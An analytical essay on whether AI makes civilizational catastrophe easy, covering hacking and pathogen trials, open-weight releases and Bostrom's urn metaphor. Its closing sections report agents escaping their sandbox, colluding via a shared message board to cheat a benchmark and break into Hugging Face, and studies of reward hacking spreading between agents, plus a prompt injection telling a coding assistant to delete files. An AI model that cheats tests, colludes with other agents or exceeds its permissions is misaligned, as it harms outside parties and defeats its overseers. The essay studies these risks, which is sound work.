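The evidence so far does not show a Type-1 vulnerability. Hacking with AI is becoming easy, but no known cyberattack has come close to devastating civilization. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage and is often described as the costliest cyberattack ever. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so losing half of it for a decade would cost more than 50,000 times as much.

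The computers that control physical equipment are a more dangerous target than office networks. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, although it got stuck on the ordinary computers around the system and never reached the specialized part. A newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. Showing that hacking poses a Type-1 vulnerability would require evidence that one person's AI-run attack could shut down essential services, such as power and payments, in many countries and keep disrupting them faster than engineers could restore them. AISI's company-network tests stop once the model has control, so they don't measure the damage or the recovery.

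A pathogen could be destructive enough, but the trials neither show nor rule out that AI has made one easy to produce. Suppose that all 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual tried, and that one success was enough to devastate civilization. For a 95% chance of at least one success, each person would need only about a 1 in 2,700 chance. A trial of 153 people could not detect a rate that low, because even if none had succeeded, the true rate could have been as high as 2%. If the residual were only eight people, each would need a 31% chance, which a trial that size could easily detect. Poor results from novices are therefore more reassuring if fewer people would try.

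A trial with current models would provide stronger evidence if novices started without a laboratory or supplies and had to take a harmless virus through the whole process. If a substantial share succeeded within a few months, most of the protection that difficulty now provides would be gone. Researchers would still need to establish that a pathogen such novices could make would be capable of killing 1.2 billion people, about 480 times Righetti's central estimate for an engineered epidemic.

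## Does caution by leading developers help once others catch up?

OpenAI's safeguards keep most people from using the full hacking ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in AISI's test. This protection lasts only until someone else offers a similar ability without effective safeguards.

According to the weakest-link argument, if one careless or hostile holder of a capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least careful holder, and extra care by the others adds little. Economists illustrate this with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

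### Nine careful developers and one careless one

Suppose ten developers have equally capable models and 100 people want help with an attack. Nine developers block every request, and the tenth blocks none. The average block rate is 90%, but attackers can choose whom to ask. The table shows how outcomes depend on their persistence. Its last two columns give the chance of at least one successful attack if each person who gets help has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding.

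| What the attackers do | Number who get help | Risk at 1 in 1,000 each | Risk at 1 in 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one developer at random and give up if it refuses | 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| Same, but half of those who meet a refusal go on to find the tenth developer | 55 | 5.4% | 99.7% |
| All find the tenth developer | 100 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

In the last row, the nine careful developers' safeguards make no difference. The middle row is probably more realistic, because someone acting on impulse may use whatever chatbot is already on their phone. But the attackers most likely to succeed are also the most likely to keep looking after a refusal. And if the help gives each attacker a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, turning away almost half of them barely changes the result.

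If the tenth developer also started blocking these requests, nobody would get help in any row. Any one of the nine could argue that its own safeguards are pointless while the tenth has none. But if all nine dropped their safeguards for that reason, persuading the tenth to adopt some would no longer achieve anything.

### How a capability reaches more people

Developers differ in capability, and the less careful ones may be behind. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was at the level a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

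Followers can catch up in several ways. First, training gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $4 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

Running a model gets cheaper too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came out five months later, cost 28 cents.

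A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models made this way don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that distillation can explain the performance of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. If he is right, preventing distillation would slow the followers but not stop them.

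Others can also catch up through leaks or theft, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A thief who broke into a developer's computers would also need only one copy.

Many developers publish their models' weights, which they can't take back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them, share them and run them on private machines. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* says bad actors then "have access by default", and objects that nearly all the defenses proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario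 Amodei, assume they don't.

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights, and the published model will keep that training. But the refusals depend on the weights, which anyone who downloads them can change. The House committee chairs say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released in August 2026.

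### How widely companies use open models

The committee chairs, both Republicans, spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs found that both startups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant that uses such models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

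Total use of open models would be hard to measure reliably, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling customers where it came from. One indication of the scale is that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for software developers at the end of March, but AI use grew so fast in between that the comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size.

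Almost all of this use is presumably harmless, but it makes withdrawing the models even less realistic, because thousands of businesses would have to find replacements. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build competing American open-weight models. That could make companies less dependent on China, but nobody could recall the American weights either.

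### What leading developers do with their head start

Developers of closed models restrict misuse in several ways, and each achieves something different while they are ahead:

- **Refusals** turn away people who make only a casual attempt. They work less well against someone who keeps rephrasing the request.
- **Account monitoring** can reveal a pattern across many requests that each look innocent. The developer can then ban the user and warn the victims. A banned user may return under another name or buy access from a reseller, as some of the attackers Britain's cyber security agency described in November had done.
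- **Vetted access** lets defenders use a capability before the public can. It depends on choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners keeping their accounts secure.
- **Withholding a model** keeps it from all outsiders, including rivals who would train on its answers, so it may also lengthen the developer's lead. But the developer gives up revenue that could have paid for its next model, and the public gives up the benefits.

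Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. Instead, it gave selected organizations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The project started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, notes that automated classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block the partners' requests. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found serious flaws in every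 major operating system and web browser, and that other models would soon be able to do the same.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and alter them. Anthropic's head start over freely downloadable models had lasted less than five months.

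In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview have similar abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 and Mythos Preview 165 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed models had reached 171 by October.

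Glasswing's partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number doesn't measure how much safer anyone became, because a flaw must still be fixed on every affected computer after it is found.

The value of such a delay depends on how long the danger would otherwise last. Suppose a capability brings a 10% chance of catastrophe in each year that it is freely available. Over the ten years after a leader develops it, a five-month delay would reduce the risk only from 65% to 64%. If defenders could end the danger within a year of the leader developing the capability, the same delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 6%.

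A leader can repeat the delay with each new model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations too, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. As long as the leader stays ahead, these delays keep the newest abilities out of most attackers' hands, but they do nothing about older abilities that are already dangerous.

### When one careless holder is not enough

Using a model that is a few months behind the best ones limits some attackers more than others. Hackers compete with defenders who repair flaws and may have better models, so a downloaded model becomes less useful against well-run networks as it ages. A person planning to make a pathogen needs only a fixed level of skill, and once a downloadable model can help them reach it, they don't need a newer closed model, however much better it is. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons, although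 the laboratory trial left it unclear how much AI helps novices make them.

Old models can still endanger neglected networks. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Yet by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to that model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

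Some harms also need a great deal of computing power. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert argues that critics of open models wrongly assume that downloading the weights is enough to match a closed model's real-world performance, when it also takes computers and supporting software. The largest open models do not fit on an ordinary home computer, but attackers can rent machines, and a single attack costs little. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, cost about $46. The same attempt against 100,000 organizations would cost $4.6 million, which most lone attackers don't have. Chip controls are meant to make computing on that scale harder to get, but they would hardly affect someone who needs only one good answer from a model.

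Attacks that take months are also easier to stop. A fraud or propaganda campaign needs working accounts, payments and rented servers, and any company providing these may notice the abuse and cut the attacker off. Even if a careless developer supplies the technology, a careful bank or hosting company can still prevent the harm.

### The case for open weights

AISI lists several benefits of open models. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for computing. They can rely on a model that its developer can't alter or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with access to the weights.

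Many supporters also think openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect a model and find its faults. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* makes this argument and cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of open models making defense easier. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 on similar grounds, saying that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, since a small hospital or a lone maintainer was unlikely to be among its first 50 partners. However, outside scrutiny can't get a dangerous fault in an open model fixed for every user, as it can with a closed model, because nobody can force a fix on people who have already downloaded the model.

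The strongest objection to restricted access is that the few companies and governments deciding who may use the most capable systems would gain power over everyone else. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns of this, and adds that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing weak computer systems. In 2026, a US government order took some of Anthropic's models offline for about eighteen days. The order would not have interrupted a customer running a model from downloaded weights. Resilient Cyber argues that the shutdown left the same hacking capability available elsewhere, made it harder for the United States to see how people were using it, and gave allies a reason to distrust American AI.

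Commercial interests complicate the debate on both sides. Lawfare quotes an unnamed source who says that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the US government to ban open-weight models. Open release is also a business strategy that lets trailing companies win customers from the leaders.

Opponents of open release think its risks outweigh its benefits once models are capable enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that developers will openly release highly capable models unless governments intervene, and that this would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for example by helping them make biological weapons. Others think it is too late to keep hacking ability from malicious actors. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with Western cyber security agencies that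 organizations should prepare for attackers who already have it. That may be correct, but it is no reason to release a model with another dangerous ability that attackers still lack.

Much of the disagreement is about which models are too dangerous to release with open weights. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic did not sign a public letter in favor of open weights but said it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert criticizes the reaction against open models but concedes that an open model as capable as Mythos is a harder case than earlier ones, where the danger was more hypothetical. For most models, openness has real benefits and society can recover from the worst misuse. The case for withholding weights is much stronger if a single misuse could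 kill millions, and testers may not know in advance whether a model is that dangerous. A developer can still publish after waiting, but it cannot undo a release that came too early.

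## Is AI misuse like drawing one ball from an urn?

Publishing a model's weights is like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn, because nobody can undo it. Much else about AI fits the metaphor badly. In the metaphor, a technology arrives in a single event that fixes its danger for good. If AI misuse works that way, any protection has to be ready before the technology arrives. But if the danger grows over many versions, people can learn from the early ones.

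The hypothesis doesn't depend on there being a single draw. Its wording refers to a set of capabilities that people attain at some point, which could happen gradually, and Bostrom notes that the urn metaphor has important limitations. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, an EA Forum post, takes the metaphor more literally, equating the risk from new technology with the chance of drawing a black ball and estimating it from the record of safe draws. Ćirković accepts the urn for philosophical thought experiments but finds it "quite suspicious" as anything more than a very crude model of the real world.

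### What the metaphor assumes

In the simple version of the metaphor, each invention is a separate ball. Its color is permanent and comes as a surprise, and the ball never goes back in the urn.

AI is hard to divide into separate inventions. A ball could be the general method of training language models, one company's series of models, or a single version. If every ball had a 1% chance of being black, a series of twenty models would carry a 1% risk if counted as one ball and an 18% risk if counted as twenty. Ćirković adds that even an invention that looks like one engineer's sudden inspiration depends on a long process of developing, testing and improving, in which most steps build on existing technology.

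Bostrom's gray balls allow for technologies that do both good and harm, but AI's balance of good and harm can also change after the draw. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview helped Project Glasswing's partners find flaws to repair, and a similar ability in GLM-5.3 is now available to anyone. Better safeguards make a hosted model less dangerous, and so do repairs to the software it might attack. Technologies can also become more dangerous. Smallpox would be a more dangerous weapon today than in 1970, because most countries have since stopped routine vaccination. Nielsen therefore thinks the hypothesis is really about collections of technologies and the institutions around them.

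The danger isn't a complete surprise either. Developers and government institutes test models for hacking and biological abilities, often before release. Both these tests and forecasts give imperfect clues. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial, and another forecast could just as easily be too low.

A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, but it can't withdraw weights that it has published. In either case, competitors will still know that such a model is possible.

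### Bostrom's amendments

Bostrom amends the metaphor himself because he wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Nobody could follow that advice if the color of each ball were a complete surprise. He makes four changes:

| Amendment | What it represents | Which problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Balls have textures that give clues to their color | Warning signs before an invention | Complete surprise |
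| Strings or elastic bands connect some balls | One invention bringing others with it | Separate inventions |
| The urn is a long tube | Technologies that must come before others | Draws in any order |
| A crowd of hands reaches in | Researchers competing for money and fame | A single inventor who can choose to stop |

Tests can be very useful even when they are unreliable. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A developer that held back every flagged model would lose about 11% of its models, and the chance that a released model was dangerous would fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

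Having many developers can cancel this benefit. If another developer ignores the warning or never runs the test, the dangerous model still gets released. A warning can also attract people to a dangerous technology. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who were drawn to power to found what became the leading AI companies.

None of the four amendments lets a ball change color or return to the urn. Bostrom deals with changing danger outside the metaphor by saying that vulnerabilities can begin and end. One could also add balls that lighten the color of others, since advances in medicine have made many diseases less dangerous, including some that a future attacker might use. But with enough such changes, the urn is no longer a simple picture, and it is easier to write down the risk directly.

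### Many small risks

Let h_t be the chance that generation t of AI models leads to civilizational devastation, assuming that no earlier generation has. Civilization gets through generation t with probability 1 − h_t. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through all the generations, so the total risk is

1 − ∏(1 − h_t)

This is the formula for many potential attackers, with generations in place of people, except that h_t can rise or fall from one generation to the next. If each of twenty generations carries an illustrative risk of 0.5%, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. If lessons from the first five generations halve the risk for the other fifteen, the total falls to 6.1%. A single draw with a 10% chance of disaster has nearly the same total risk as the first case, but it gives no chance to learn from earlier generations and reduce the risk.

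Learning may not keep up with the technology. If the risk starts at 0.5% and grows by a tenth with each generation because each model can do more, the cumulative risk over twenty generations is 25%. Repeated risk is therefore not automatically safer than a single draw.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that statistics cannot settle whether the urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or empties the urn. When a risk is repeated, smaller incidents can provide evidence much sooner, so people may be able to learn from them before a devastating one occurs. If survivable incidents are ten times as common as devastating ones, the chance that the first incident is survivable is 10 in 11, or about 91%. If the two are equally common, it is only 50%.

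Hacking has produced many survivable incidents, such as the attacks on the European Commission and South Korean banks. A highly contagious pathogen might produce none, because the first successful release could kill billions. Failed attempts can also serve as warnings, but only if someone recognizes them. No one recognized Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack, which left the cult free to go on to use sarin.

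### Risk from new technology and risk from existing technology

Counting by generation leaves out how long each generation stays in use. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner deal with this by separating "state risk", which depends on the technology a society already has, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. They treat Bostrom's urn as a model of transition risk.

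They are concerned with extinction and equally permanent losses, but the same mathematics applies to lesser catastrophes. If X is the risk rate summed over all future time, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X), or about 90% when X = 0.1. That chance is above zero only if X is finite, so the risk has to fall toward zero fast enough. A yearly risk of 1%, then 1/2%, then 1/3%, and so on, adds up without limit, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the yearly risk is instead 1%, then 1/4%, then 1/9%, and so on, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 1.6%.

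The distinction matters for proposals to stop AI development, which would end the danger only if all of it came from creating new models. Attackers could still use models that had already been downloaded. If those models carried a constant 0.5% risk of devastation a year, the chance of devastation within a century would be 39%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about returning to the world of 1924. It may have been safer than today's, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the Cold War again.

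AI misuse involves both kinds of risk. A new model can give attackers an ability that nobody is ready for, and an old one can remain dangerous as long as its targets stay unprotected. A pause would prevent new dangers and give defenders time to address existing ones, but it would help much less if they didn't use the time.

### Where the urn fits

Some events in AI resemble drawing a single ball from the urn. For example, once someone publishes a working recipe for a weapon, readers can copy it within minutes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls such irreversible steps "one-way doors", including the use of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and notes that AI can spread much faster than nuclear technology. But a release determines only who can get the technology, and how much harm it does still depends on defenses.

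A capability can also appear suddenly between two versions. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, while the newer GPT-6 Astra always did. Gradual improvement can produce such a jump because many steps must go right in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the attack 3% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it 72% of the time. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But testing individual steps would give a developer some warning that testing the whole attack would not.

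Thresholds also make the safety of earlier versions weaker evidence that later ones will be safe. Suppose a series of twenty models carries a total risk of 9.5%, all of it from the fifteenth model, the first that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. After ten safe releases, the remaining risk would still be 9.5%. If the same total risk were spread evenly over the twenty models, about 4.9% would remain.

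Small steps can hide a large change even without a threshold. Suppose each new model increases the number of people who could carry out a certain attack by 10%. A developer that compared its model only with the best one available would find a small increase each time, yet twenty such models would increase the number almost sevenfold. Bostrom describes a similar danger in a version of "worse global warming", in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time without much visible harm before temperatures shoot up. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI, would reveal the gradual change.

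### AI as a faster hand

Besides being a ball itself, AI can help people draw other balls from the urn by helping them find other technologies. In Bostrom's amended metaphor, strings connect AI to a great many other balls. Barnett and Scher worry that advanced AI could lead to technologies the world is not prepared for, such as nanotechnology and weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Weapons that undermine deterrence would create a Type-2a vulnerability because they would tempt states to strike first, while a cheap pathogen design could create a Type-1 vulnerability.

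Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of faster discovery. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

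The release shows that a company can try thousands of mathematical problems at once, including ones that specialists might have left alone for decades. Proofs are not weapons, and mathematicians can check them without a laboratory, but searching this widely could change which technologies people find as well as when they find them. Nielsen expects that most of the technologies physics allows will never be discovered, because there are too many possibilities to search. A faster search would find more of these technologies, both dangerous and protective.

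AI could also speed up its own development. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* that AI already automates a major part of AI research, because most of the people he meets at leading developers now write all their code through AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, which is close to the highest score the test can reliably measure.

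But writing code is only part of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies as early evidence for the claim in its title. AI agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but in much of AI research it isn't.

AI will probably speed up discovery most where ideas can be tested quickly. A computer can check a proof within minutes, and a hacker can quickly see whether an attack on a test machine works. A new pathogen or a new theory takes much longer to test. AI is therefore likely to speed up the discovery of software flaws more than the invention of biological weapons, at least until it can also run laboratories. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws faster, but they still have to install the repairs.

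Faster invention leaves less time to learn. In the earlier example of twenty generations with a risk of 0.5% each, suppose people learn a lesson from the fifth that takes two years to put into practice and then halves the risk of each later generation. If one generation arrives each year, seven carry the full risk and the total risk is 6.5%. If five arrive each year, fifteen carry the full risk and the total is 8.4%.

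Speed can also reduce risk by shortening the time people spend with dangerous technology before they have good defenses. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Their argument relies partly on richer societies being willing to pay more for safety. The 2024 version is less definite about transition risk. Speeding up all inventions doesn't change the total risk if the danger of each one doesn't depend on when it arrives, but it can increase the total if inventions are more dangerous when they arrive close together.

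The case for speed applies to technology as a whole. It doesn't support speeding up attack tools while defenses fall behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, and acknowledge that bad policy could reverse the result.

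### When to put protection in place

The choice of risk model matters most for deciding when to introduce protection. Suppose a measure halves the risk, and governments can introduce it either at the start or after five generations of AI models.

| | Twenty generations at 0.5% each | One draw at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.5% | 10% |
| Protection after five generations | 6.1% | Too late to help: 10% |
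| Protection from the start | 4.9% | 5% |

With repeated risk, waiting adds 1.2 percentage points, which might be worth accepting if early experience makes the measure cheaper or better designed. With one draw, waiting adds 5 points, and the experience comes too late to help.

Trial and correction also requires people to act on what they learn, and Bostrom doubts they will do so in time. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament, and efforts against global warming have also been slow. He acknowledges one success, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But ozone loss took years to become severe. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or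 days to respond, too little time to build new protections.

Preparing in advance is also difficult, because nobody knows exactly what to prepare for. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A government that corrected its mistakes after every hacking incident could become very good at stopping hackers and still be unprepared for a pathogen. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, including kinds of harm that have never happened. Some of these scenarios will turn out to be impossible, so protection that works against many of them, such as early detection of any new disease, is a better investment than protection against only one.

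AI developers partly decide whether misuse is like drawing one ball from an urn. A company can run a new model on its own computers for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the danger looks manageable. Misuse during those months gives the company a chance to correct mistakes before it publishes the weights, which it can't undo. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which was long enough to test safeguards but probably too short to learn much from real attackers. Even several months might reveal little about a biological attack, because an attacker could spend the whole time preparing. Protection against such an attack would have to be in place before the weights came out.

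## Do autonomous AI agents add new actors who could cause catastrophe?

Bostrom's hypothesis assumes that the actors are human. The third feature of his semi-anarchic default condition is a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives" among people and states. The apocalyptic residual is a tiny minority of people.

AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, need not have the same mix of motives as humans. A million agents might include none that want to cause destruction, or they might all be copies with the same strange goal. Read literally, the hypothesis doesn't cover such a world, because its default condition assumes a human mix of motives. That is a flaw in the wording, since leaving the default condition in this way wouldn't make anyone safer.

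### Four ways an agent can do harm

| What happens | Whose aim it serves | Effect on the number of actors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out a harmful order | The user's | No new actor, but an unskilled person may become able to act |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | The attacker's | No new actor, but the attacker gains the agent's access |
| The agent makes a mistake | Nobody's | A new source of accidents |
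| The agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | Its own | A new actor |

An obedient AI agent increases the number of actors able to cause catastrophe, but not the number of people who want mass death. It also replaces human accomplices. Aum Shinrikyo trusted only about a dozen insiders with its weapons work, and a cult with obedient agents would need fewer people.

Attackers usually hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. In July 2025 someone slipped a command into Amazon's Q coding assistant, which had nearly a million installs, telling it to delete users' files. Amazon said no customers lost anything, but a single attacker had come close to controlling tools on a great many machines.

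Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call it misuse when an AI system obeys a malicious user or is hijacked, and misalignment when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. They warn that most real cases will mix several causes.

AI agents that could cause a catastrophe by mistake, or by pursuing goals no one gave them, increase the chance that at least one actor will cause one. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If a million agents have the same power but are each a thousand times less likely than a person to cause one, they add as much risk as the people, and the total roughly doubles.

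### Copies that fail together

That calculation treats the agents as independent, but copies of one model have the same trained parameters, so they all have the same flaws. A million agents that decide separately pose a different risk from a million whose behavior depends on a single shared flaw, even if each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of acting harmfully in both cases.

| | Independent agents | One shared flaw |
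|---|---|---|
| Average number that act | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one acts | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that 1,000 or more act | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

A shared flaw is far safer than independent flaws when one agent is enough to cause the catastrophe, as with a contagious pathogen, but only a shared flaw can produce a catastrophe that takes a thousand agents, as with easy nukes.

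If copies of a model share its flaws, the number of copies matters less than the number of different models and how reliable each one is. It would be very optimistic to put the chance that a new model has a serious flaw at one in a million. If the chance were one in a hundred, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of thirty models had such a flaw.

You can learn something about every copy of a model by testing one, which is hardly true of people. But tests can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 10,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a million runs a day would produce 300 failures. Copies in real use also receive different tasks and instructions, so a shared flaw may appear only in those that encounter certain situations.

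### The Hugging Face attack

The clearest case of agents acting on a goal nobody gave them is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and that agents stuck on these began leaving notes for one another on an internal server.

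The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that produced the answer to any exercise, but a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the automatic scorer would reject these answers. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their results.

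OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The break-in was serious but fell far short of civilizational devastation.

The agents targeted a company because it was an obstacle to passing a test OpenAI had given them, not because they aimed to harm anyone. If agents like these ever caused a catastrophe, it would probably be a side effect of pursuing some ordinary goal. Under Bostrom's scheme, a developer that released such agents in good faith would have created a Type-0 vulnerability. If the developer knew the risk and released them to stay ahead of a rival, the vulnerability would be closer to Type-2a.

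The attack also fits neither column of the table above. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to one highly persistent internal model, so a tendency shared across agents mattered a great deal. But many agents joined only after reading the board. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, so a human attacker might be able to hijack them in the same way.

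### Cheating that spreads

An experiment can separate the influence of other agents from a model's own tendencies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

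Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could see their teammates' earlier work, and 94% of those who had seen a cheat that the system accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, or may simply learn a method that works.

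He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across all 12 networks, cheating was far more common among agents that had a cheater next to them (44%) than among the others (2%). When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

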